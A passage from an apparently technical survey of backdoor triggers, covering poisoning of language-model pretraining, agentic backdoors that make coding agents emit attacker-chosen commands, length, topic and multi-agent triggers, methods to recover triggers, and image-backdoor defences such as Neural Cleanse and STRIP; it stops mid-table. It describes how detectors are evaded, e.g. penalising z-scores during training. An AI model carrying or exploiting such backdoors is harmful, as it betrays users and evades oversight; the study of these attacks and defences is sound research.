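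Physical triggers have little counterpart in typed text, because the text reaches the model without passing through a sensor. They are possible in speech, because a microphone records whatever sounds are in the room. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) mentions particular audio patterns and noises as triggers in speech recognition. A tone above about 20 kilohertz would be a physical trigger that people can't hear, but speech software that samples sound 16,000 times a second can only represent frequencies up to 8 kilohertz. The tone would therefore have to leave some trace at lower frequencies to reach the model.

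### A nearly constant number of documents

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker may be able to get poisoned text into the collection. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the collection. If so, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to poison more of it.

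Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. Half of the models, including all those of the two larger sizes, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The rest, at the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

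The trigger was a fixed string meant to make the model produce gibberish, a harmless behaviour. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poisoning rate fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, while the attack worked about equally well. The rate, the standard figure in image experiments, is therefore a poor guide to the attacker's effort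 here.

Two further experiments also found that the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than their share of the data. In one, the researchers resumed the pretraining of a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned (briefly trained further) a finished chat model to comply with harmful requests only if the trigger followed them. Strings that looked similar to the trigger seldom activated these backdoors, unlike those that Microsoft found. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack.

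The figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to one simple behaviour that the model produces directly after a fixed string. Souly and colleagues measured it immediately after pretraining, whereas commercial models go through several more stages before release.

### A file path as the trigger

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor through those later stages. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing computer commands. The trigger was meant to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker.

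One study compared two triggers. One was a row of ten rare Japanese punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read them. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could already exist on Anthropic's computers, so an employee's normal request could supply the trigger.

Some of the poisoned documents also imitated conversations in which an agent responds to the trigger, while others stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command. The prose worked better. With the file path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 92.7% using prose and 3.2% using imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than something the model has learned as a fact.

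The 92.7% is not an attack success rate of the usual kind. For each of about 1,000 prompts, the researchers drew 32 responses and counted a success if at least one contained the command. If a model gives the command with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)³²

With p = 0.05, this is already 81%, so a model that fails 19 times out of 20 can score highly. The table shows both measures for the models trained on prose, after all training.

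| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with a success in 32 responses | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The figure to compare with the success rates for images is 50.9%, since those count one answer per input. The 32-response measure is relevant to an attacker who needs only one success among many users. But it repeats the same prompt, whereas real users would make different requests, and some prompts hardly ever work. At 1.7 billion parameters, a uniform 10.9% chance would give a success in 97.5% of prompts, not 51.9%. The successes must have been concentrated in certain prompts or in some of the three training runs. (The measure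 also counts commands that the agent writes, not ones it has carried out, although an automated check judged 98.5% of a sample of the file-path commands to be workable.)

File paths that never appeared in the poisoned data worked as well as those that did. After the first stage of later training, the largest model scored 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on old ones, so the models had learned the general pattern of the paths rather than memorizing specific ones. The large gap between the path trigger and the rare-string trigger is harder to interpret, because Hu and colleagues tested them in different kinds of task. They tested the path in requests to set something up, where running an extra command is natural, and the rare string in unrelated tasks, after removing any that involved downloading or installing anything.

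Models trained without poison never produced the command. The poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of responses to tasks without a trigger, which were general command-line requests and the rare-string tasks without the string. Hu and colleagues describe no control that uses set-up requests with a different path. Such a control would show more directly how much of the effect depends on the word "anthropic".

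In a single run with the rare string, they also lowered the poisoning rate to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. When sampled 32 times per prompt, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the command at least once for only 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues' successful attack used a tenth as many documents but a similar number of tokens, so a document count that is enough to cause gibberish is not enough for every behaviour.

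### Conditions, topics and triggers absent from the data

Some text triggers are conditions that many different inputs can meet. *Backdooring Bias* describes virtual prompt injection, in which a model gives slanted answers whenever someone asks about the attacker's chosen topic. The condition can also be a date. A model can detect the current date only through its input, so *ContextBench* (2025) includes a model that uses news headlines as a proxy for the date and responds to those from 2023 with a hostile sentence.

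Trigger conditions can be quite specific. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentioned the books. Another of their backdoors activated only when a prompt both claimed a connection with the federal government and asked for a position on policy. To make the boundaries sharp, they included in the training data prompts that nearly met the conditions, paired with normal answers.

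*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger. The backdoor can activate when the number of tokens reaches a threshold, lies between two limits, or equals an exact value. The attacker pairs naturally long texts with the target output, avoiding filler that might become an accidental trigger. As few as 90 poisoned samples were enough. The attack is possible because language models must encode the order of tokens, and that information also reflects how many there are. A conversation can pass the threshold as it continues, so an innocent user may activate the backdoor without typing anything unusual.

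A backdoor is inductive if the model generalises from its training data to a trigger that those data never contained. Hu and colleagues' new file paths are a mild case. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a stronger one, in which models insert security flaws into code when the context suggests that they are working alongside other AI agents. Five kinds of evidence that other agents were present, including messages between agents in a log and code changes written by bots, were left out of training. A model trained on a broad range of other signs still inserted flaws in 97.6% of cases with the excluded signs according to one automatic check, and in 66% according to another. A model trained on a narrow range reached 18.5%. The broad training set was also larger, so variety may not fully explain the difference. Although the signs were new, the model had already been trained to respond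 to the presence of other agents. Hu and colleagues also cite an attack on pretraining in which the trigger need not appear explicitly in the data.

These cases do not fit definitions written for images. Li and colleagues' survey defines a trigger as the pattern that the attacker uses both to generate the poisoned samples and to activate the backdoor. With an inductive backdoor, the pattern used to generate the poisoned samples differs from the one that activates the backdoor. When the trigger is length or topic, the attacker may not have changed the input at all. The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is then zero, so there is no change to classify as visible or invisible. The same is true of unedited photographs of striped cars, but an inspector can at least point to the stripes, whereas the length of a conversation is not located in any particular word.

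The distinction between static and dynamic triggers also needs care when applied to text. Li and colleagues call an attack sample-agnostic if all poisoned samples contain the same trigger. In the multi-agent case, the condition is always the same, but the words that indicate it can differ completely. Wu and colleagues' test, which subtracts the clean sample from the poisoned one, has no direct equivalent for texts of different lengths.

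### Recovering an unknown trigger

An auditor who has a suspect model but not its training data may want to find the trigger itself. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 119 trillion three-token sequences. Several methods from 2026 narrow the search, and most of them look for a fixed string.

Microsoft's scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training text. When the researchers prompted a backdoored model with the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, it often reproduced pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects this output, extracts recurring strings and ranks them by their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its response much more predictable. Inexact versions of a trigger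 can also activate the backdoor, so a fragment may be enough to confirm a suspected one.

The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors that produce varied insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six models. The paper adds that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the memorisation step on one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data.

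Trigger inversion also works on text, and its results depend on the trigger's length. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compared two inversion methods, CSO and ML, on four models and two datasets. The scores appear to be the number of tokens recovered over ten runs.

| Trigger | CSO | ML |
|---|---|---|
| "seriously" (one token) | 10 of 10 in every test | 10 of 10 in every test |
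| "Tell me seriously" (three tokens) | 24 to 30 of 30 | 7 to 19 of 30 |
| "Briefly" (two tokens) | 14 to 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 in every test |

*CSO-LLM* (2026) found a similar pattern in text classifiers. Several older methods could recover the single token "mb" in some settings, but fell furthest behind CSO on the three-token phrase.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids running the suspect model. The method requires the original model from which someone made the suspect by fine-tuning, and about five clean models fine-tuned from the same original. It subtracts the original weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference responds to each token v in the vocabulary. This raw score s(v) is almost useless by itself, because all fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares it with the mean μ(v) and standard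 deviation σ(v) of the scores from the clean models:

z(v) = [s(v) − μ(v)] / σ(v)

If "the" scores 50 in the suspect model, and the clean models average 49 with a standard deviation of 2, its z-score is 0.5. If "ledger" scores only 12, but the clean models average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, its z-score is 8, so it ranks far higher than "the".

For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" as its top candidate out of 49,152. It found a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The auditor still has to work out the rest of the phrase, and Khilar makes no claims for models much above a billion parameters. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it by adding a penalty on the z-score during training. This kept the trigger out of first place every time and did not weaken the backdoor. However, it requires control of the training, which an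 attacker who supplies only data does not have.

For comparison, Khilar reports that the best published result from a method that does run the model, apparently Microsoft's scanner, was detecting 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Recovering one string does not necessarily identify everything that activates a backdoor, as the trigger families in Feng and colleagues' *Lilith* experiments show for images.

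If the trigger is a topic or a tone, there may be no string to recover, so Haselhorst and colleagues look for the kind of input that activates the backdoor. They train a public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because these prompts do not activate the backdoor. They then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models differ.

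Prompts that activated the Harry Potter backdoor scored 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, while related prompts that did not activate it scored 3.7. An auditor could therefore notice that prompts about the books rank unusually high, even without thinking to test for Voldemort. The backdoor with two conditions was less distinct, scoring 7.0 for the full trigger and 3.7 for near misses. The method also detected a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, though it indicates only roughly what a trigger is, not its exact wording.

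The method can only reveal a subject that the test prompts touch on. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of prompts, most of them generated without knowledge of the backdoors, but they added a few groups close to the triggers by hand because they expected any large collection to include such prompts. That expectation is reasonable for a subject like Harry Potter. To find a length trigger, the auditor would need test prompts of many lengths and would have to notice that the highest-ranking ones shared a length rather than a subject.

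## Classifying a given attack on every axis

Definitions written for image triggers are hard to apply when the trigger is the length of a text, but researchers also disagree about well-known image attacks. For example, WaNet, which bends every picture in the same way, is static in one published classification and dynamic in two others. Most of these disagreements come from different definitions rather than different beliefs about how the attacks work.

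### Four published schemes

In their survey, first posted in 2020 and revised in 2022, Li and colleagues derive their categories from one optimisation problem. The attacker chooses a trigger t from a set of candidates T, together with the network's weights, to minimise

R_s + λ₁R_b + λ₂R_p

R_s is the share of clean pictures that the network gets wrong, R_b is the share of triggered pictures that do not receive the attacker's label, and R_p is the share of poisoned pictures that a person or a machine can detect. The λ's weight the second and third terms. Several of the axes correspond to parts of this problem. An attack is invisible if its poisoned pictures add nothing to R_p, and optimised if T contains more than one candidate. Taken literally, the second definition means that an attacker who picks one of three stickers has an optimised trigger. The survey has seven main axes: the five trigger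 axes, whether all triggered inputs receive the same label, and whether the attacker knows the training data.

Wu and colleagues instead organise their classification by the steps of the attack, dividing ten distinctions among the functions g₁ to g₄. Variation between samples is the only trigger axis they place under g₃, which merges the trigger with the picture, rather than under g₁, which makes the trigger. They split this axis into two distinctions, sample-agnostic or sample-specific, and static or dynamic. The boundary between g₁ and g₃ is not strict. Poison Ink, for example, makes its trigger by extracting the edges in a picture and colouring them, so the variation already arises in g₁.

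The scheme closest to the five axes is in *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on removing backdoors. The paper defines six properties in one line each. The sixth, "causality", is whether all triggered inputs lead to the same output.

The 2025 computer-vision survey by Abbasi and colleagues instead uses a single "trigger type" list of patch, blended, semantic and transformation triggers, although a trigger can be more than one of these. Abbasi and colleagues accept such overlaps and cite the 2017 paper by Chen and colleagues under all four types. The glasses in that paper count as both a patch and a semantic trigger, and its blending counts as both a blended and a transformation trigger.

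| Axis | Li and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Chang and colleagues | Abbasi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible or invisible | Separate axis | Making the trigger | "Visibility" | Part of trigger type |
| Semantic or non-semantic | Separate axis | Making the trigger | "Semanticity" | Part of trigger type |
| Manual or learned | Separate axis | Making the trigger | "Optimality" | No axis |
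| Digital or physical | Separate axis | Making the trigger | "Space" | No axis |
| Variation between samples | One axis | Merging trigger and picture, two axes | "Genericity" | Part of "representation stage", which describes how the network encodes the backdoor |

### The pixel-difference test

Only Wu and colleagues give a formula for variation between samples, based on the difference between a poisoned picture x′ and its clean original x. The trigger is sample-agnostic if

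x′ᵢ − xᵢ = x′ⱼ − xⱼ

for every pair of pictures i and j, and sample-specific if the two sides differ for every pair.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 50 in one photograph and 200 in another, and the trigger's value there is 255. Pasting a white square over it changes the pixel by 205 in the first photograph and by 55 in the second. Blending at a weight of 20% gives 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 255 = 91 in the first and 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 255 = 211 in the second, so the pixel changes by 41 and 11. Under a literal reading of the formula, both triggers are sample-specific, even though they are standard static triggers.

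This is true of any blend, because blending with weight a changes a pixel by a(t − x), which depends on the pixel's original value x. Wu and colleagues suggest that a linear merging function makes a trigger sample-agnostic, but blending is linear and still fails their test. A trigger passes if it adds a fixed amount to each pixel. Adding 16, for example, turns 50 into 66 and 200 into 216, but a pixel that is already nearly white cannot rise by the full 16.

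The test also gives odd results for other kinds of trigger. With racing stripes, the attacker changes only the label, so the difference between the original and poisoned picture is always zero and the trigger counts as sample-agnostic, even though the stripes vary from car to car. Random patches nearly always count as sample-specific, although they don't depend on the pictures. If just two of 500 poisoned pictures happen to have the same difference, the attack fits neither definition.

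### Does the trigger depend on the picture?

A trigger counts as static here if neither its pattern nor its parameters depend on the picture, and as sample-specific if either does. The parameters include its position, its blending weight and, for a warp, the displacement of each pixel. A white square, a blended cartoon and WaNet's warp are all static, because the attacker can choose all of these details before seeing the picture. ISSBA is sample-specific, because its encoder computes the pattern from the picture.

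Some researchers already use the idea informally. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) states that the appearance of a sample-specific trigger depends on the image that carries it. It gives WaNet as an example of an invisible attack, not a sample-specific one.

One objection is that ISSBA also has fixed parameters, since the attacker uses the same encoder and the same hidden text every time. A second check helps to separate it from the warp. The square, the blend and the warp can all be written as

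x′ = Ax + b

where A is a fixed recipe for mixing the picture's own pixels and b is a fixed pattern to add. For the 20% blend, A multiplies every pixel by 0.8, and b is a fifth of the trigger picture. For the warp, A moves colours to nearby positions and b is zero. No single A and b describe ISSBA's encoder, which adds different patterns to different pictures. The difference matters to the network as well, since on ImageNet ISSBA's patterns mostly failed when copied to another picture.

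A trigger that passes this check is static, apart from small effects of rounding and brightness limits, but a static trigger can also fail it. For example, hiding a text in the last binary digits of the pixel values fails because the change to each value depends on whether its last digit already matches. Every poisoned picture still ends up with the same digits in the same places, much as every picture with a patch has the same white pixels, so the trigger is static. Wu and colleagues, however, class it as sample-specific.

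### Seven attacks on five axes

The table classifies one trigger from each attack, because some papers use several. It gives a reason wherever researchers disagree or a definition fits badly.

| Trigger | Visibility | Meaning | Design | Form | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* white square | Visible | Non-semantic | Manual | Digital | Static |
| Blended cartoon | Visible at the weight that activates it, though most schemes say invisible | Semantic on the broad definition, because people recognise the cartoon | Manual | Digital | Static |
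| WaNet warp | Invisible, though people who knew the signs spotted 61% | Non-semantic | Manual, because random draws set the warp | Digital | Static, because every picture gets the same warp |
| ISSBA noise | Invisible | Non-semantic | Learned, though the encoder's training does not measure attack success | Digital | Sample-specific |
| Refool reflection | Visible but plausible, though most schemes say invisible | Arguably semantic on the broad definition, because people recognise a reflection | Manual, because a hand-written formula adds the reflection | Digital | Dynamic, because some settings vary at random |
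| Racing stripes | Visible | Semantic on both definitions | Manual | Physical, because the stripes were on the car before the photograph | Dynamic, because stripes differ between cars |
| VSSC flower | Visible | Semantic on the broad definition, because an editing model adds the flower | Closer to manual, because nobody optimises the flower against a classifier | Digital in training, digital or physical in use | Sample-specific when drawn, dynamic when real |

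The design of the VSSC flower is hard to classify because it fits neither the usual definition of a manual trigger nor that of a learned one. The attacker uses a language model and an image-editing model but does not optimise the trigger. Triggers found through Wenger and colleagues' search for common objects in photo collections also fit neither definition.

### Why published classifications differ

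In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues classify WaNet as both sample-specific and static, which is possible because they record these properties on separate axes. A single axis could not record the combinations found in seven of their 20 attacks.

| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-agnostic | 10 attacks, including *BadNets* and Blended | 4, including Refool |
| Sample-specific | 3, including WaNet | 3, including ISSBA |

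*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) has one axis, on which a trigger is static if it is fixed and dynamic if it depends on the image. It therefore lists WaNet as dynamic. A random patch would be neither, since it is not fixed and does not depend on the image. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also calls WaNet dynamic, on the grounds that warping creates an image-specific trigger. The warp itself does not depend on the image, although the pixel changes it causes do.

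Wu and colleagues class Refool as dynamic because its settings are random. Lee and colleagues list it as static, in a subgroup of attacks with several triggers that all lead to the same class. They call a trigger dynamic only if it depends on the input, and a reflection chosen at random does not. The two classifications are compatible because they use different definitions of "dynamic".

The disagreement over Blended is harder to resolve. A table in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* marks Blended as semantic, presumably because of the Hello Kitty cartoon. But Chen and colleagues also blended in random noise, which has no meaning. The table also marks Blended as invisible, and a person can't recognise a cartoon they can't see. It marks *BadNets* as non-semantic, although Gu and colleagues used stickers of a bomb and a flower as well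 as a yellow square.

Agreement between tables is sometimes weaker evidence than it looks. *BackdoorBench*, the survey with the pixel-difference formula and the VSSC paper all classify WaNet as sample-specific, but Baoyuan Wu, Zihao Zhu and Li Liu co-wrote all three, so the agreement is not surprising.

Individual entries can also be wrong. In their table, Wu and colleagues list Marksman, whose generator can aim at any class, as keeping correct labels, but in their text they describe it as changing them. They also give Souri and colleagues' Sleeper Agent as an example of a sample-specific trigger. That attack computes a different faint change for each poisoned picture, but the trigger that activates the backdoor is one fixed patch.

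### Training and use

Sleeper Agent is easier to classify if the poisoned samples and the triggered inputs are treated separately. So are the blended cartoon, which can be much fainter in training than in use, and the VSSC flower, which can be a drawing in training and a real flower in use.

DAR, Lee and colleagues' attack, is harder to classify. The attacker searches clean pictures for a pattern that many of them nearly share, for example in the 4 × 4 block of pixels in the bottom right corner, and picks the block p that has a chosen fraction of the other pictures' corners closest to it. The attacker relabels the pictures with those corners as the target class, without editing them, and later activates the backdoor by pasting p into the corner of another picture. On ImageNet, with a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.2%.

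In the training data, DAR's trigger is part of the original photographs and varies slightly between them. In use, it is an ordinary static patch. It is learned, because it comes from minimising a distance over the data, and non-semantic, because a 4-pixel-wide piece of background has no recognisable meaning. Unedited training pictures therefore do not show that a trigger is semantic. Li and colleagues expect semantic attacks to use such pictures, but DAR uses them with a non-semantic trigger.

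### Independent axes and rare combinations

Visibility, design and variation are largely independent, since there are attacks with all eight combinations.

| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, manual | White square | Random patches |
| Visible, learned | TrojanNN, a stamp optimised to excite chosen neurons | Nguyen and Tran's input-aware patterns |
| Invisible, manual | WaNet | Poison Ink |
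| Invisible, learned | AdvDoor's universal perturbation | ISSBA |

Meaning and physical form are more closely tied to the other axes. A semantic trigger has to be visible, at least when someone looks for it, because people must recognise it. Semantic triggers are also rarely learned, because an optimiser that adjusts pixels tends to produce noise or texture rather than a recognisable object such as a hat. An attacker who wants a meaningful trigger therefore usually chooses from a list of objects.

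Few triggers are both invisible and physical, because faint patterns are usually lost when a camera captures them. ISSBA, for example, failed after its images were printed and recaptured. Abbasi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between hiding a trigger and making it robust.

*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* describes an apparent exception, an attack on object detectors called TransCAB. It exploits image resizing to hide the trigger in training photographs, and a real object then activates the backdoor. Han and colleagues hid traffic cones in their training pictures in a similar way. In both attacks, someone inspecting the full-sized training pictures cannot see the trigger, but anyone at the scene can see the object. To stay invisible at the scene, a trigger would have to be something that the sensor records but people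 cannot perceive.

Physical triggers are also rarely static in the strict sense, because a real object seldom appears at the same size, angle and position in two photographs. A mark on the lens would be an exception, because it moves with the camera. Sample-specific physical triggers are even harder to achieve, because the attacker would have to predict the photograph, compute a pattern from it and place that pattern in the scene before the picture is taken. This might be feasible with a projector and a fixed camera, but not with a sticker on a road sign.

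## Which triggers each defence can find

Most defences look for one property of a trigger, so an attacker can often evade them by choosing a trigger without that property. The frequency detector described earlier relies on sharp edges and noise, so it misses smooth triggers. Shifting or shrinking each input works only on triggers that depend on an exact position. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, that it still works when the input is blended with another image, or that it produces a distinct pattern in the network's internal features.

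### The smallest patch that works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes an early and widely tested form of trigger inversion, designed for a customer who has a trained network and some correctly labelled pictures. To make a clean network label every picture as a truck, an attacker would have to cover much of each picture with truck-like features. If the network contains the white-square backdoor, a few white pixels are enough. The customer can therefore work out how large a patch each class needs and check whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the others.

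The method describes a patch by a pattern t, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the picture, and where it is 0, the picture stays as it was. For each class c, the search solves

min over m and t of Σ L(F((1 − m)x + mt), c) + λ|m|

Here x runs over the clean pictures, F is the network, L is the loss, and |m| is the sum of all the numbers in the mask. This objective is much like the attacker's objective for a learned trigger, with the size of the mask as the penalty. The software adjusts λ as it runs so that the patch makes the network classify more than 99% of the pictures as class c.

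Suppose the search finds these mask sizes for ten classes: 12, 57, 58, 60, 62, 63, 64, 66, 69 and 71. The median size is 62.5, and the median distance from it is 4. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 gives about 5.9, which is comparable to a standard deviation. Each mask's anomaly score is its distance from the median size divided by this figure. A score above 2 suggests a backdoor if the mask is smaller than the median. The smallest mask scores about 8.5, and the next smallest scores only 0.9.

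The test uses medians because an outlier hardly affects them. The standard deviation of the ten mask sizes is 16, mostly because of the smallest mask, whose size is 12. If the test used the standard deviation instead, that mask would score only 2.9.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored networks. Four had white squares covering about 1% of the picture as triggers, and two had larger triggers that an earlier team had optimised to activate chosen neurons. All six networks scored above 3, while the clean versions scored below 2. The method also detected squares of randomly coloured pixels. In a face-recognition network with one class for each of 1,283 people, it also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. The full search on that network took 5.2 hours because it repeats for every class. Abandoning unpromising classes early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

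### Triggers too large for the search

Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels. Detection failed above 14 × 14, about 19% of the picture, because the backdoor's mask was as large as the masks of classes without a backdoor. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for the face network. They explain that classes without a backdoor need larger masks when there are more classes to tell apart, so a larger trigger can still be detected.

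A trigger spread over the whole picture can exceed this limit even if it is too faint to notice. In a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, blending at a weight of 0.2 means a mask of 0.2 at each of the 1,024 pixels, or about 205 in total. The honest classes in the worked example need only 57 to 71. Unless a small piece of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor, the search would therefore find an ordinary truck-like patch instead of the blended trigger, and "truck" would not stand out. A warp is even harder to find, because no choice of m and t can reproduce it. The mask and pattern apply the same colours to every picture, whereas a warp takes each pixel's new colour from elsewhere in the same picture.

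The search also relies on one pattern working on nearly all pictures, so it missed Nguyen and Tran's input-aware triggers. A backdoor that works only on pictures from one class, such as dogs, doesn't meet this condition either. To find it, the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes separately, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes. Wang, Yao and colleagues found one such backdoor on handwritten digits this way.

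The outlier test assumes that most classes have no backdoor. It became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes had one, although the search still recovered the right trigger for each of them. This supports the suspicion that Neural Cleanse missed Salem and colleagues' dynamic triggers partly because they had planted one for every class.

*Pick your Poison* (2023) describes two further failures. On CIFAR-10, the search produced a "trigger" that looked like an aeroplane and caused pictures to be classified as aeroplanes, although nobody had poisoned that class. This illustrates the indistinguishability argument that a strong natural feature can have the same effect as a planted one. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss even a small patch.

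### Mixing the input with other pictures

STRIP examines each input instead of the model. It mixes the suspicious image with a series of clean ones and records the network's prediction for each mixture. If a photograph of a dog is mixed with a ship and then with a frog, the predictions of a network without a backdoor should change or become uncertain. If the photograph contains a trigger that survives the mixing, a backdoored network keeps predicting the attacker's chosen label, such as "truck".

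Entropy measures this uncertainty. If the network gives the classes probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If the network assigns a mixture a 50% probability of being a dog and 50% of being a ship, the entropy is 1. If it assigns 99% to truck and 1% to dog, the entropy is 0.08. STRIP averages the entropy over all the mixtures and flags inputs with an unusually low average.

A white square usually survives when STRIP mixes two pictures. In an equal mixture with a picture whose corner has a brightness of 40, the square's brightness drops from 255 to about 148, but it is still a bright square in the right place. A cartoon blended in at a weight of 0.2 drops to 0.1, and it was much less effective at that weight in Chen and colleagues' face experiment. When a warped picture is mixed with another, half of every pixel's value comes from a picture without the warp. A pattern computed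 from a picture of a dog no longer matches the picture once a ship is mixed in, which fits Nguyen and Tran's finding that STRIP could not detect their triggers.

The position of the trigger matters too. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) reports that STRIP fails when the trigger is near the centre of the picture or overlaps the main object. This is a particular problem with physical triggers such as sunglasses, which worked best in the middle of the face.

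### Poisoned samples that stand apart

Activation clustering and spectral signatures are two early defences that search the training data for poisoned examples. In both, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and records its internal features for every example, usually from one of the last layers. In the running example, the network has learned to label both the 5,000 real trucks and the 500 poisoned photographs "truck", but it relies on the trigger to label the poisoned ones, so the two groups' features should differ.

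Activation clustering splits the examples under each label into two groups, putting examples with similar features together. If one group is much smaller than the other and clearly separate from it, the defender has reason to suspect poisoning. In the truck folder, the smaller group would ideally be the 500 poisoned photographs.

Spectral signatures looks for the direction v in which the features under one label vary most. If f(x) is the list of features for picture x, and μ is the average list for that label, the picture's outlier score is

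[(f(x) − μ) · v]²

and the defender removes the pictures with the highest scores. Suppose that one feature detects the square, with a value of 10 for the poisoned photographs and 0 for the real trucks. Its average is 0.91. Along this feature, a poisoned photograph scores 9.09², or about 83, and a real truck scores 0.91², or about 0.8.

This works only if the square accounts for most of the variation. In the example, the square feature has a variance of 8.3. If differences in paint give another feature a variance of 16, the method selects the paint feature instead and discards trucks in unusual colours. With only 50 poisoned photographs, the variance of the square feature would fall to about 1.

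Neither method needs the triggers to look alike, so both could find invisible or varying ones if the network gives the poisoned samples similar features. Learned clean-label triggers are harder to find. *Narcissus* adds a pattern rich in truck features to pictures of real trucks, so the poisoned pictures probably won't form a separate group. Semantic triggers are hard to tell apart from clean subgroups, which can also form separate groups. Fire engines could do so in the truck folder without any attack.

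In *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tested spectral signatures on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training pictures in each of 100 classes. Averaged over several attacks and networks, the ASR after the defence was 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 64% at 1%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. More poison makes an attack stronger even without a defence, but the ASR may also have risen because the poisoned pictures came to outnumber the real ones in the target class. At a rate of 20%, a dirty-label attacker adds 10,000 poisoned pictures to a class with 500 real ones, which makes the real pictures the outliers.

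### Searching among features

Wang, Mei and colleagues moved trigger inversion from pixels to internal features. They examined networks with six kinds of backdoor and found the neurons that contributed most to the attacker's output. These neurons had nearly the same values in most triggered pictures, whatever else the pictures showed. The triggers included a warp and input-aware patterns, which change the pixels differently in every picture.

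Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network into a part A, which turns a picture into features, and a part B, which turns features into class scores. It trains a second network, G, to alter pictures, and looks for a mask m that selects features instead of pixels:

min over G and m of L(B((1 − m)a + mt), c)

Here a is the features of a clean picture, and t is the average of the selected features in pictures that G has altered. The search requires G to keep each picture close to the original, the selected features to be nearly the same in all the altered pictures, and the mask to select only a small share of the features, by default 5%. FeatureRE therefore assumes a small, constant change among the features rather than a small patch.

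For each trigger in the table, Wang, Mei and colleagues trained 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks on CIFAR-10. The figures give the percentage of these 40 networks that each method classified correctly, so a method that labelled every network clean would score 50%. ABS, DeepInspect and K-Arm are earlier inversion methods.

| Trigger | ABS | DeepInspect | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
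| *BadNets* patch | 95% | 95% | 100% | 98% |
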